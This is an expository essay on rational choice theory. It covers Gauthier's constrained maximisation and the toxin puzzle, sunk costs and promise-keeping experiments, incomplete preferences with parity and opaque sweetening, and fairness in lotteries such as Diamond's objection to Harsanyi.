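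Whether it pays to be constrained depends on how well people can recognise each other. Suppose they meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and he exploits her. In all other cases, both players defect and get 1. The expected payoffs are then

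- constrained: r × (3p + 1 − p) + (1 − r) × (1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward: r × (4q + 1 − q) + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 + 3rq

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/2r.

If half the population is constrained (r = 0.5), successful recognition (p) has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation (q). If only a tenth is, it has to be more than six times as likely. For example, when r is 0.5 and p is 0.8, a constrained maximiser has an expected payoff of 1.65 and a straightforward one 1.45 if q is 0.3, but the straightforward maximiser does better if q is 0.5. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Translucency alone is not enough to make constraint the better disposition, because the required accuracy depends on the payoffs and on how many other people are constrained.

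Even if the condition holds, the benefit may come from the disposition rather than the act. Derek Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It was rational for him to take the drug, although his actions under its influence are irrational. Hana's decision to help Tom might be irrational in the same way, even if it was rational to become someone who would make it.

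Gauthier answers that we should judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the options they make available, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating selects it. Hana could not have received Tom's help if she had deliberated like a straightforward maximiser. A theory on which people should achieve their aims is self-defeating if following it makes them worse at doing so, and Gauthier thinks we should prefer a theory that isn't. He concedes that his opponent's view involves no contradiction. They disagree about whether a theory of rational action has to be one that people would do well to follow. This is a reasonable requirement for a theory of how to make decisions, but someone who wants a standard for judging individual acts can reject it, as Bales did for act-utilitarianism.

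### Foolish assurances and threats

Gauthier did not think people should keep every assurance. Someone who sincerely promises to attend a trivial meeting, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for a vital interview, should break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay if it is worth $100 to him, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. If sellers thought he would renege on any offer he came to regard as too high, they would not deal with him. Gauthier therefore proposed the following test for someone who has given an assurance.

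1. She estimates how well her life will go if she does the best thing compatible with the assurance.
2. She estimates how well it would have gone if she had given no assurance.
3. If the first is at least as good as the second, she keeps the assurance.
4. Otherwise, the assurance was foolish, and she does whatever is now best for her.

Hana expects a payoff of 3 if she helps Tom and would have had 1 without the assurance, so she helps. Suppose she hurts her back, and helping would now reduce her payoff by c instead of 1. She still helps as long as 4 − c is at least 1, so c can be as high as 3. A straightforward maximiser would stay at home if helping reduced her payoff at all.

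The test gives odd results when luck is involved. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that hail will destroy Hana's crop just after Tom has helped to bring it in, leaving her with 0, or −1 if she then helps him. Without Tom's help she would get 1 if there is no hail and 0 if there is. An agreement to help whatever the weather is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 to her, against 0.8 for working alone. But if the hail comes, she is worse off keeping her assurance than if she had never given it, so under the test she need not keep it, even though Tom has done the same work. A resolute chooser would still help him. In a footnote, Gauthier mentions a related problem, about an assurance with a bad side effect that nobody expected, and suggests that people could solve it by assessing whole policies.

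The test also rules out most threats. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers maintain a lane that both use. The first proposes to stop, because the second will have to maintain it anyway. The second threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so she should not carry it out. Since she knows this in advance, she cannot sincerely make the threat. MacIntosh (2022) contrasts this with Gauthier's 1984 theory, under which it was supposedly rational both to keep assurances and to carry out threats of retaliation.

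It is hard to see how Gauthier can justify treating the two differently if he judges ways of deliberating by their effects. Suppose the lane is worth 3 to the second farmer if they share the work, 2 if she does it all, and 0 if nobody does it. If a sincere threat works 90 per cent of the time, being willing to carry it out is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, while being unwilling is worth 2. Judged by its effects, being willing is the better procedure, even though it leads her to ruin her own lane in one case out of ten.

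### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, isolates one part of the farmers' story, the benefit of having an intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention, the money will be in your account before it is time to drink, and you will keep it whether or not you drink. The rules forbid you to arrange outside incentives or hire a hypnotist. You believe the billionaire can tell what you really intend.

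Suppose the million is worth 100 to a chooser and the day's illness is worth −1. Getting the money and drinking is worth 99, getting it without drinking is worth 100, and getting nothing is worth 0. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will not drink, so she can't form the intention to drink and gets 0. A resolute chooser forms the intention, drinks, and gets 99.

Gauthier thinks drinking the toxin is rational. He points out that people would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths in the morning, if the billionaire would accept this as evidence of their intention. Deciding to drink is an easier way to get the same money. His opponents agree that being able to form the intention would be good, but deny that this is a reason to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank.

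The toxin puzzle is a better test of resolute choice than the farmers' story. Tom has worked in Hana's fields and relied on what she told him, so most people will think she owes him help. Gauthier set moral reasons aside, but readers will find that hard to do. Nobody relies on you to drink the toxin, and the case for drinking it is much less persuasive. This suggests that helping Tom seems right because it is fair to him, not because resoluteness is valuable.

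Bratman thinks drinking the toxin is not rational. His theory includes a *no-regret condition*, under which a person considers how she will see her choice at the end of the plan, or at suitable stages along the way. If the saver takes the treat on day 10, she will regret it on day 13, so she has a reason to keep to her plan even though she now prefers the treat. If you refuse the toxin, you will be glad the next day that you refused. Hana would not regret staying at home either, so the condition gives her no reason to help Tom. Bratman does not treat the condition as absolute, because people sometimes regret things they were right to do.

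These limits help him answer the charge of rule worship. J. J. C. Smart made this charge in 1956 against utilitarians who would follow a generally useful rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. Similarly, someone who has reconsidered a plan, and found that abandoning it would be better in every way she cares about, seems to be worshipping the plan if she carries on. Imani is not doing this when she turns down the concert, since she has not reopened the question. Nor is the saver, because she has a reason to resist, based on how she will later see the matter. The charge is most damaging to Gauthier and McClennen, who say you should drink the toxin even though you know that drinking it will gain you nothing. They can reply that you would never have had the money without being willing to drink, but you already have the money by the time you drink.

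In more recent work, Bratman has moved closer to the standard theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now suggests that a person who should keep to a plan against her present preferences is under rational pressure to change those preferences, and if she does, she can act on them in the usual way. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that such a person needs a plan at all. Someone who takes a break from writing an important memo can always surf the web for one more second without missing her deadline, but she must stop in time. In their view, she only needs to go back to work often enough to finish, and she can do this without having decided when to stop, even though at each moment one more second of surfing would be slightly better.

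### Money already spent

A person who keeps to a plan because of something in the past may seem to be making the mistake that economists call honouring sunk costs. Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, describes a couple who paid a $100 non-refundable deposit for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, both feel unwell and would rather be at home, but they think they can't afford to waste the $100. Economists would tell them to turn back. To see why, suppose another couple in the same position paid no deposit but started with $100 less. Both couples now have the same money, prospects and preferences, so they should make the same decision.

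Bass points out that the same argument counts against keeping promises. Suppose you promised to collect a neighbour's post but have since fallen ill, and even allowing for his likely annoyance, you are indifferent between collecting it and not. Someone with the same preferences and prospects who had promised nothing would have no reason to collect it, and on the standard theory, neither would you. A defender of the theory might reply that you value being a person who keeps promises and would lose that by not collecting the post. But the couple could equally say that they value being people who honour sunk costs. Bass concludes that the standard theory is incomplete, not that the couple should drive on.

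Gauthier's theory distinguishes the two cases. Tom helped Hana because she intended to help him, so she gained from having that intention. The resort would have taken the couple's $100 whether or not they meant to turn up, so their deposit gives them no reason of Gauthier's kind to carry on.

Honouring sunk costs can still be useful. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, describes Nozick's argument that people can use this tendency to stop themselves acting against their own considered judgement. Someone who knows she will feel too lazy to go out on the night of a play can buy a ticket in advance, because she hates to waste money. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, argues that Nozick fails to refute the economists' doctrine that sunk costs should be ignored. An economist can accept the ticket example, since the theatre-goer is using her dislike of waste to bind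 herself, as Ulysses used a rope. The Prindle Institute essay also imagines a family deciding whether to go to Yosemite despite wildfire smoke. If cancelling would cause quarrels later, it may be best to go in order to avoid them, rather than because of the money already spent.

Bass suggests instead that a composer who has written half a symphony might have a reason to finish it that she would not have to start another of equal merit. Symphonies, like some other works, take a long time to make, and their value depends on how their parts fit together. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has argued similarly that it can be reasonable to act so that other people's past efforts were not in vain. A maximiser could include both considerations by valuing the completed work and the redeemed effort. She would then have to describe outcomes partly by their history, as Sen did with Nora's mangoes.

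Past choices may also matter when a person cannot rank her options. According to the business school IESE, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue in a paper that people with incomplete preferences can have good reasons to stick to what they first chose, because doing so keeps their choices consistent.

### Why people keep promises

Experiments give some idea of why people in Hana's position often help, though they can't settle whether she ought to help Tom. In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of students play a game much like the farmers'. The first player could opt out, which gave each player $5, or trust the second player. The second could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player a 5/6 chance of $12. Without communication, 56 per cent of first players trusted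 their partners and 44 per cent of second players chose to roll. When second players could send a message beforehand, these figures rose to 74 and 67 per cent.

Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt. They argued that people dislike letting others down and that a promise raises what others expect. Suppose the second player thinks the first player expects her to roll with probability t, and g is the strength of the second player's guilt. She then believes the first player expects $10t on average, so keeping the $14 is worth 14 − 10gt to her and rolling is worth 10. She rolls if gt is above 0.4. If a promise raises t from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of g above which she rolls falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

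But people may also dislike breaking their word. If the second player dislikes it as much as losing an amount k, she rolls if k is above 4, whatever the first player expects. The economist Christoph Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching partners. Pairs exchanged messages, and then one member of each pair made a similar choice about money. Before choosing, some of these deciders got a new partner at random. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the new partner did not know about it. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else would therefore expect as much as the old one. Among deciders who had made a promise, 73 per cent chose the generous option if they kept the same partner, compared with 54 per cent if they were switched to someone who had received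 another person's promise. If guilt about disappointing expectations were the whole explanation, the two figures should have been about the same.

Later studies suggest that expectations also matter. In *Promises and Expectations*, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) used a random device to vary how much recipients expected, and found that people were more likely to keep their promises when the recipient expected more. In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Stremitzer (2019) used written scenarios and found evidence for both motives, and that expectations had more influence when a promise had created them. People may act differently with real money, but this pattern would explain why Vanberg's deciders gave less weight to expectations that someone else had raised. The wording of a promise can matter too. In *Bare Promises*,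 Charness and Dufwenberg (2010) let players send only a ready-made promise or a blank message, and the ready-made promise had much less effect than messages people wrote themselves.

Vanberg's result fits Clara, who gives special importance to her own promises, but it does not show how she reaches her decision. A maximiser with a k of 5 keeps her promise when breaking it would gain her $4 and breaks it when the gain is $6. Someone who does not count the money as a reason would keep the promise in both cases. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to raise the gain from breaking a promise while leaving the promise and the recipient's expectations unchanged.

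## Choosing when the options cannot be fully ranked

Hana knows that her payoff from staying at home is 1 higher than from helping Tom. Other people cannot say which of their options is better, so they have no such figure to act on or resist. Ines could become a lawyer or a poet. After months of thought she prefers neither career, and she does not find them equally good. Her preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes their own remark that it is "very dubious" whether an idealisation that includes this axiom is appropriate or even convenient.

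### Why a ranking may have gaps

Ines's choice between law and poetry comes from *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025). Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and she has no precise rate at which she would trade one for the other, though she may have a rough one. Suppose she gives law 8 for pay and 3 for fulfilment, and gives poetry 3 for pay and 8 for fulfilment. If the weight on pay is w and the weight on fulfilment is 1 − w, law scores 3 + 5w and poetry scores 8 − 5w. She thinks any value of w from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable and cannot narrow the range further.

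| Weight on pay | Law | Poetry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 |

A pay rise worth x adds wx to the score for law, where w is the weight on pay. If w is 0.4, law overtakes poetry only when x is above 2.5, so any smaller rise leaves the careers unranked. Joseph Raz called this insensitivity to small improvements the mark of incommensurability.

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* distinguishes two kinds of incompleteness. Incompleteness is *tentative* if a person has not yet ranked a pair of options but might do so after more thought or with more information. It is *assertive* if she has concluded that there is no ranking to find. If Ines's incompleteness is tentative, she might do well to spend a month in a law office before deciding. If it is assertive, the month will not help, and she has to choose without a ranking.

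### Optimal and maximal options

Let S be the menu, let x R y mean that x is at least as good as y, and let x P y mean that x is strictly better. Sen defined two sets:

- the optimal set, B(S, R), contains every x in S such that x R y for all y in S;
- the maximal set, M(S, R), contains every x in S such that y P x for no y in S.

When Ines considers law and poetry, the optimal set is empty and the maximal set contains both careers.

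Sen applied the distinction to Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two haystacks. On the usual reading, the ass was indifferent, so both haystacks were optimal and it could have eaten either without loss. Sen was more interested in the possibility that it could not rank them. In that case neither haystack was optimal, and an ass that insisted on an optimal option would wait for ever. But both were maximal and better than starving, so it had good reason to eat one of them.

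Four results connect the two sets when the menu is finite and R is transitive.

- Every optimal option is maximal.
- There is always at least one maximal option, although there may be no optimal one.
- If there is an optimal option, the two sets are the same. An optimal option is at least as good as any maximal one but not strictly better, so the maximal one must be as good as it, and therefore at least as good as everything else.
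- Let R⁺ be the ranking that treats every unranked pair as a tie. The options that are maximal under R are exactly those that are optimal under R⁺.

The as-if representation in the last result does not make choosing with gaps ordinary maximisation, because R⁺ need not be transitive. Under R⁺, law is level with poetry, and poetry is level with slightly better-paid law, but better-paid law is strictly better than law. No utility function can represent this pattern.

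The difference can show up in behaviour. Offered law or poetry, Ines might take law. If better-paid law is added to the menu, she might take poetry, but she would never take law at the lower salary. This violates Samuelson's weak axiom, since she takes law over poetry from the first menu and poetry over law from the second. Unlike Nora with her mangoes, she satisfies the contraction condition, because an option that is maximal on a long menu stays maximal when other options are removed. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes how Eliaz and Ok (2006) weakened Samuelson's axiom to fit such choices. In their version, if a person refuses an option, the menu must also contain an alternative she would accept, and she must never take the refused option when that alternative is available. For Ines, the refused option is lower-paid law and the alternative is better-paid law.

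Maximality rules out some options but does not determine which of the remaining ones an agent should take. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), two-stage procedures explain a variety of human behaviour. People first find the maximal options and then choose among them using a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. The paper proves that a fully rational person with two utility functions will look only boundedly rational to an observer who forces her to choose between incomparable options.

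Incomplete preferences matter for software that infers what people want from their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that such software usually assumes "Boltzmann rationality", which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Ines is as likely to choose poetry as law, and as likely to choose poetry as better-paid law, but never chooses law at the lower salary over law at the higher one. The model has to give all three options the same utility, so it wrongly predicts that she will choose the lower salary over the higher one half the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list alternatives that can represent incomplete preferences, including utilities expressed as vectors or intervals.

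### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued that people often *satisfice*, taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Sen argued that satisficing is still maximising in the weak sense of choosing a maximal option. Suppose Omar is selling his house and is content with any offer of £300,000 or more. If he would accept £305,000 as readily as £310,000, the higher offer does not rank above the lower by the goal that guides his choice. Both offers are maximal by that goal, and both are better than £250,000.

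This works only if we infer Omar's goal from what he will settle for. He presumably also likes money, and if we rank the offers by price, £305,000 is not maximal when £310,000 is available. Sen's argument is more convincing if Omar has not worked out how the two offers compare, perhaps because the higher bidder seems less reliable. The weak sense of maximising also excludes very little, since any choice by a person with no strict preferences counts as maximising.

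### Parity and commitment

In Sen's definitions, no relation holds between two unranked options. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that a relation can hold between two options even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls options related in this way *on a par*. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes this as a fourth value relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

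In one argument, Chang claims that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, although neither seems better and they do not seem exactly equal. Mozart was more creative than some very bad painter, so those two are comparable. We can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, running from the bad painter to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement could not make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. A critic can reply that small steps often add up to a difference in kind, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

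Parity does not change which options are maximal, but Chang thinks it allows a distinctive way of choosing. Ines would proceed as follows.

1. She compares the careers by the reasons their own features give her, such as pay and fulfilment.
2. If one career is better, she chooses it.
3. If they are on a par, she can commit herself to one of them, say poetry, by putting her will behind what is good about it.
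4. This commitment gives her a new reason to be a poet, and she now has most reason to be one.

Unlike Sen's commitments, Chang's need not separate Ines's choice from her own welfare or goals. If the commitment adds 1.2 to poetry's score whatever the weight on pay, poetry scores 7.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 6.2 at 0.6, compared with 5 and 6 for law. To make law better across the whole range, a firm would have to offer a pay rise worth more than 5.5, compared with 2.5 without the commitment.

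Critics object that this is arbitrary. Ines had no more reason to commit herself to poetry than to law, so it is hard to see how her commitment could justify the choice any better than a coin toss would. Chang's procedure does at least prevent people from justifying any choice they like by committing themselves to it. Commitments create reasons only when the other reasons leave the choice open, so Ines can't make a worse career rational by committing herself to it.

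The arbitrariness remains, but it may do no harm when she first chooses, since both careers are permissible and she has to take one. Giving the commitment weight afterwards is harder to defend. If a firm offers her a rise worth 4, law would be better on every weighting if the commitment didn't count, but not if it did. If she can withdraw the commitment whenever she likes, it is unclear why it should count against accepting. Bratman's less ambitious explanation is that people should not reopen a settled question without good cause, but a large pay rise seems to be a good cause.

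### Agreement among several utility functions

The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 give Ines a set of utility functions, one for each weight. Economists have used such sets to extend expected utility theory to agents with incomplete preferences. Earlier, in 1962, Robert Aumann dropped completeness but kept a single function. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher expected utility. But a lottery can have a higher expected utility without being preferred, because the function also assigns numbers to lotteries she cannot rank.

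Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) showed how a set of functions can reproduce her preferences exactly. If her preferences over lotteries meet suitable versions of the other axioms, there is a set U such that

L is weakly preferred to M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in U.

If the functions disagree, she has no preference.

Truman Bewley's theory, first set out in 1986, uses one utility function and a set of probabilities. Suppose Ines can take a bet that pays her 10 if it rains and costs her 6 if it does not. If p is the probability of rain, the bet is worth 16p − 6. She thinks p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, which puts the bet's value anywhere from −1.2 to 2, and she has no preference between taking and refusing it. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless every probability in the set favours a change. So Ines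 refuses the bet, but if she already held it, she would not give it away.

People can be unsure of both their values and the probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, proposed separate measures for the gaps in a person's beliefs and in her tastes, but separating them requires assumptions. *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops both completeness and the axiom that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. The agent's preferences then correspond to a set of pairs, each combining a probability function with utilities that can vary from state to state.

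The choice data reported in *Ever since Ellsberg* do not fit these models neatly, because they show incompleteness and intransitivity together. Multi-utility models allow only incompleteness, since they require transitivity. Theories based on regret require completeness, so they allow only intransitivity. A theory could allow both, but *Ever since Ellsberg* reports that nobody has yet developed one in the form that standard models of risk and uncertainty share, or tested one against data.

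### An option that is never best

An agent who rules out an option only when every function ranks the same alternative above it will often have many options left. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility of the available options under at least one permissible combination of probabilities and utilities. Suppose Ines has two utility functions and a third career to consider, a part-time legal job that leaves some time for writing.

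| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 10 | 0 |
| B (poetry) | 0 | 10 |
| C (part-time law) | 4 | 4 |

C is maximal, because the second function ranks it above A and the first ranks it above B. But neither function, nor any mixture of the two, ranks C highest. If the first function has a weight of λ and the second 1 − λ, A scores 10λ and B scores 10(1 − λ). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while C always scores 4. So Ines may choose C if she only has to choose a maximal option, but not if she has to choose an E-admissible one.

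Ryan Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* gives a similar example with desserts. Apple pie is the tastiest and blueberries are the healthiest. Cantaloupe cake is slightly tastier than the blueberries and slightly healthier than the pie. Someone who cares only about taste and health may be unable to rank any two of the three, even though no way of weighing taste against health makes the cake her first choice.

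Levi's test has the advantage that Ines can always defend her choice as the best on some acceptable view of her values. Someone might defend C as a sensible compromise, since a lawyer with no time to write scores 0 on the second function. If Ines values balance for its own sake, she has a third utility function that rewards it, and if that function gives A and B 3 each and C 4, C is also E-admissible. The test is therefore a bad guide to compromises only when the set of utility functions leaves out something she cares about.

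If Ines can toss a coin between A and B, the toss has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so both rank it above C. With the toss available, C is no longer even maximal. Ines therefore prefers the toss to C, although she prefers neither of its possible results, A or B, to C.

### Opaque sweetening

Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) introduced a puzzle about gambles that are easy to compare even though their prizes are not. Suppose Ines cannot rank a skiing holiday (A) against a beach holiday (B), even if one of them comes with an extra $20. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the voucher for A and which gets the voucher for B, then adds $20 to the larger box.

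| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A + $20 | B + $20 |
| Regular box | B | A |

Hare cautiously favours the view that she has to take the larger box. His theory, prospectism, uses every utility function that fills the gaps in her ranking consistently. If $20 is worth 0.1 on one of these functions, the larger box's expected utility is 0.1 higher on that function, whichever holiday it ranks first. Every function assigns some positive value to the extra money, so the larger box has the higher expected utility on all of them.

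The principle of stochastic dominance gives the same answer. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that the principle applies even when some outcomes are not comparable. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites as an advantage that the principle can rank gambles even when their expected value is undefined.

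Other philosophers think Ines may take either box. If the coin landed heads, the larger box contains A + $20 and the regular box contains B, and she does not prefer A + $20 to B. If it landed tails, the larger box contains B + $20 and the regular box contains A, and she does not prefer B + $20 to A. So she knows that, however the coin landed, she does not prefer the contents of the larger box to those of the regular one. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defend a principle that permits taking an option that is never worse than the others. Miriam Schoenfield, whom Doody quotes, worries that a theory which requires taking the larger box is "imposing requirements that transcend what we actually care about".

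Doody shows the conflict by adding a third box, which contains A if the coin landed heads and B if it landed tails, but no money. It offers the same chances of the same prizes as the regular box, so Ines should apparently be indifferent between them. The larger box is better than the third box by $20 however the coin landed, so it should be better than the regular box too. To avoid this conclusion, she has to deny that gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good. Doody points out that people who think she may take either the larger or the regular box already have a reason to deny this, because they care about how the prizes compare in each state, not just how likely each prize is.

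### Recent arguments for the larger box

Francis and Gustafsson defend the larger box. They first argue against the claim that Ines may always adopt the attitude she would have if she knew how the coin had landed. Suppose one gamble pays an extra $20 on heads and another pays it on tails. She knows that she will prefer one of them once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. Similarly, suppose she can bet on either side of a coin, winning $8 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. She knows that one of the bets would turn out better than not betting, but she should refuse both because each loses $1 on average.

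The other side can narrow its principle so that Ines adopts an informed attitude only when she knows precisely what it will be. This avoids both counterexamples, because in them she does not know which gamble she will prefer. The principle still applies to the two boxes, where she knows she will be unable to rank the prizes either way. The narrower principle does need some further defence.

Francis and Gustafsson's second argument is harder to avoid. Let F be a weekend of food poisoning, which is worse than either holiday in every respect Ines cares about. Someone draws one of three balls, each equally likely to be drawn.

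| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | F |
| Gamble 2 | F | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | F | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | F |

Each gamble differs from the one before only in that F and a holiday have swapped colours. The two colours are equally likely, and Ines can easily compare a holiday with food poisoning, so she should not care which colour brings which. By Savage's sure-thing principle, she can ignore the colour whose prize stays the same. She should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only in that A and B are swapped. If she is indifferent to that swap, she should also be indifferent between the regular box and Doody's third box, so the $20 makes the larger box better.

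Anyone who rejects this argument has to give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or indifference to the swaps that involve food poisoning. Critics of the sure-thing principle usually have Allais's problem in mind, but that problem gives them little reason to take the regular box. Buchak's theory, for example, gives up independence but keeps stochastic dominance.

Doody raises a different objection to prospectism, based on gambles that never turn out better than an alternative and sometimes turn out worse. The following gambles, which Francis and Gustafsson use for another purpose, can illustrate the objection.

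| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 5 | A + $20 | B | A |
| Gamble 6 | A | A + $20 | B |
| Gamble 7 | B | A | A + $20 |

If someone adds $1 to every prize in gamble 6, it has slightly better prospects than gamble 5, so prospectism requires Ines to choose it. But if the ball is red, gamble 6 leaves her $19 worse off than gamble 5 would, and if the ball is green or blue, she cannot rank the two results. Doody finds it implausible that she has to choose a gamble that she knows will not give her anything she prefers and that has a 1/3 chance of giving her something worse.

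Francis and Gustafsson reply by considering the gambles without the extra $1. If being sometimes better and never worse made a gamble preferable, Ines would prefer 5 to 6, 6 to 7, and 7 to 5. Doody claims only that Ines *may* choose the gamble that is never worse, and this permission does not by itself create a cycle of preferences. Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons for the permission equally support a preference. This seems right if the 1/3 chance of a better result counts in favour of a gamble and the unrankable results carry no weight.

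They also explain why the money should matter. In a version with careers, the first gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The second gives poetry on heads and law on tails, with $1 more in salary either way. Poetry is equally likely in both, so concern for fulfilment favours neither gamble, while concern for money favours the second. Someone who ignores the extra dollar because she can't rank the outcomes overall is responding to her overall judgements about the careers rather than to what she values in them.

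### Whether the gaps are the problem

Some philosophers instead conclude from cases like these that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes a case in which an artist's life and a banker's life cannot be ranked, even if the artist's life is slightly improved. A coin toss will determine which life each of two people has.

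| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, with slightly improved lives | Both bankers |

Lottery 2 gives each person the same chance of being a banker as lottery 1 does, and the same chance of being an artist, but with a better life as an artist. It therefore seems better overall, by what Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. But neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of lottery 1, since each comparison involves lives that cannot be ranked. By a principle they call Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, so lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that the two lives must be rankable, although they accept that someone who thinks some lives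 cannot be ranked could reject Negative Dominance instead.

Francis and Gustafsson give an independent reason to reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a job offers a choice between a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and each extra day as much as the last, would prefer the fixed package. She might prefer it even if she could not rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes. Ines's preference for a coin toss between A and B over the part-time job violates Negative Dominance in the same way.

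This argument therefore doesn't rule out incomplete preferences if an agent ranks one gamble above another only when all her utility functions agree. People who think Ines may take either box have fewer ways to reply, because comparing prizes state by state commits them to Negative Dominance. If they also want to allow incomplete preferences, they have to deny that lottery 2 is better, even though it gives both people better chances.

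## Duties and fairness when outcomes are uncertain

Tossing a coin to decide which of two people becomes an artist and which a banker can matter because it gives each person the same chance, regardless of how the two lives compare. Some people would accept slightly worse prospects overall in return for a fair chance for everyone, and expected utility theory has trouble accommodating this preference. It has similar trouble with people who think some acts are always wrong but can't be sure whether they are about to commit one.

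### A fair draw

In Sen's example, Dr. Chang has one dose of medicine for two sick children. The dose has a 91 per cent chance of curing one, here called Ana, and a 90 per cent chance of curing the other, Bo. Suppose neither will recover without it. Dr. Chang would rather draw lots than give the dose to either child outright.

If a cure is worth 1, treating Ana is worth 0.91, treating Bo is worth 0.90, and tossing a coin between them is worth 0.905. The expected utility of a toss is the average of the expected utilities of the two options, so it can never be higher than both. Preferring the toss also violates independence. Dr. Chang presumably thinks treating Ana is at least as good as treating Bo. If each option is mixed with an even chance of treating Ana, the first mixture is the same as treating Ana and the second is the coin toss, so independence requires treating Ana to be at least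 as good as the toss.

Dr. Chang prefers the toss to each of its possible results. Gaps in Dr. Chang's ranking would not explain this preference. Ines preferred a toss between law and poetry to a third career, but she had no reason to prefer the toss to both law and poetry.

Dr. Chang may hate being the one who decides which child gets the medicine, which is the motive Sen had in mind when he wrote about chooser dependence. Or Dr. Chang may want each child to have a chance. If a hospital rule assigned the dose to Ana, a doctor with the first motive would be relieved, but a doctor with the second would still object on Bo's behalf.

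The economist Peter Diamond raised the second concern in a 1967 reply to John Harsanyi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Harsanyi had derived a form of utilitarianism from little more than expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that an option is better if it gives every person better prospects. Diamond's example, adapted here to the two children and a dose that is certain to work, compares two policies.

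| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Ana recovers | Ana recovers |
| Policy 2 | Ana recovers | Bo recovers |

The policies have the same result on heads, so by the sure-thing principle only tails matters. On tails one child recovers under either policy, and an impartial judge does not care which. The judge should therefore be indifferent between the policies. Diamond thought policy 2 was better because policy 1 gives Bo no chance. He was willing to accept the sure-thing principle for a person's choices about her own life, but not for choices about how to treat several people.

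### Fairness as part of the outcome

A defender of expected utility can reply that receiving a dose through a fair draw is a different outcome from simply being assigned one. Let f be the value of the draw's fairness. Tossing the coin is then worth 0.905 + f, and Dr. Chang should toss it if f is above 0.005. If the dose had only a 5 per cent chance of curing Bo, the toss would be worth 0.48 + f, and f would have to be above 0.43. This fits the common view that a lottery is most appropriate when people's claims are nearly equal. The reply also deals with Diamond's example, because the two policies no longer have the same outcome if the coin lands heads.

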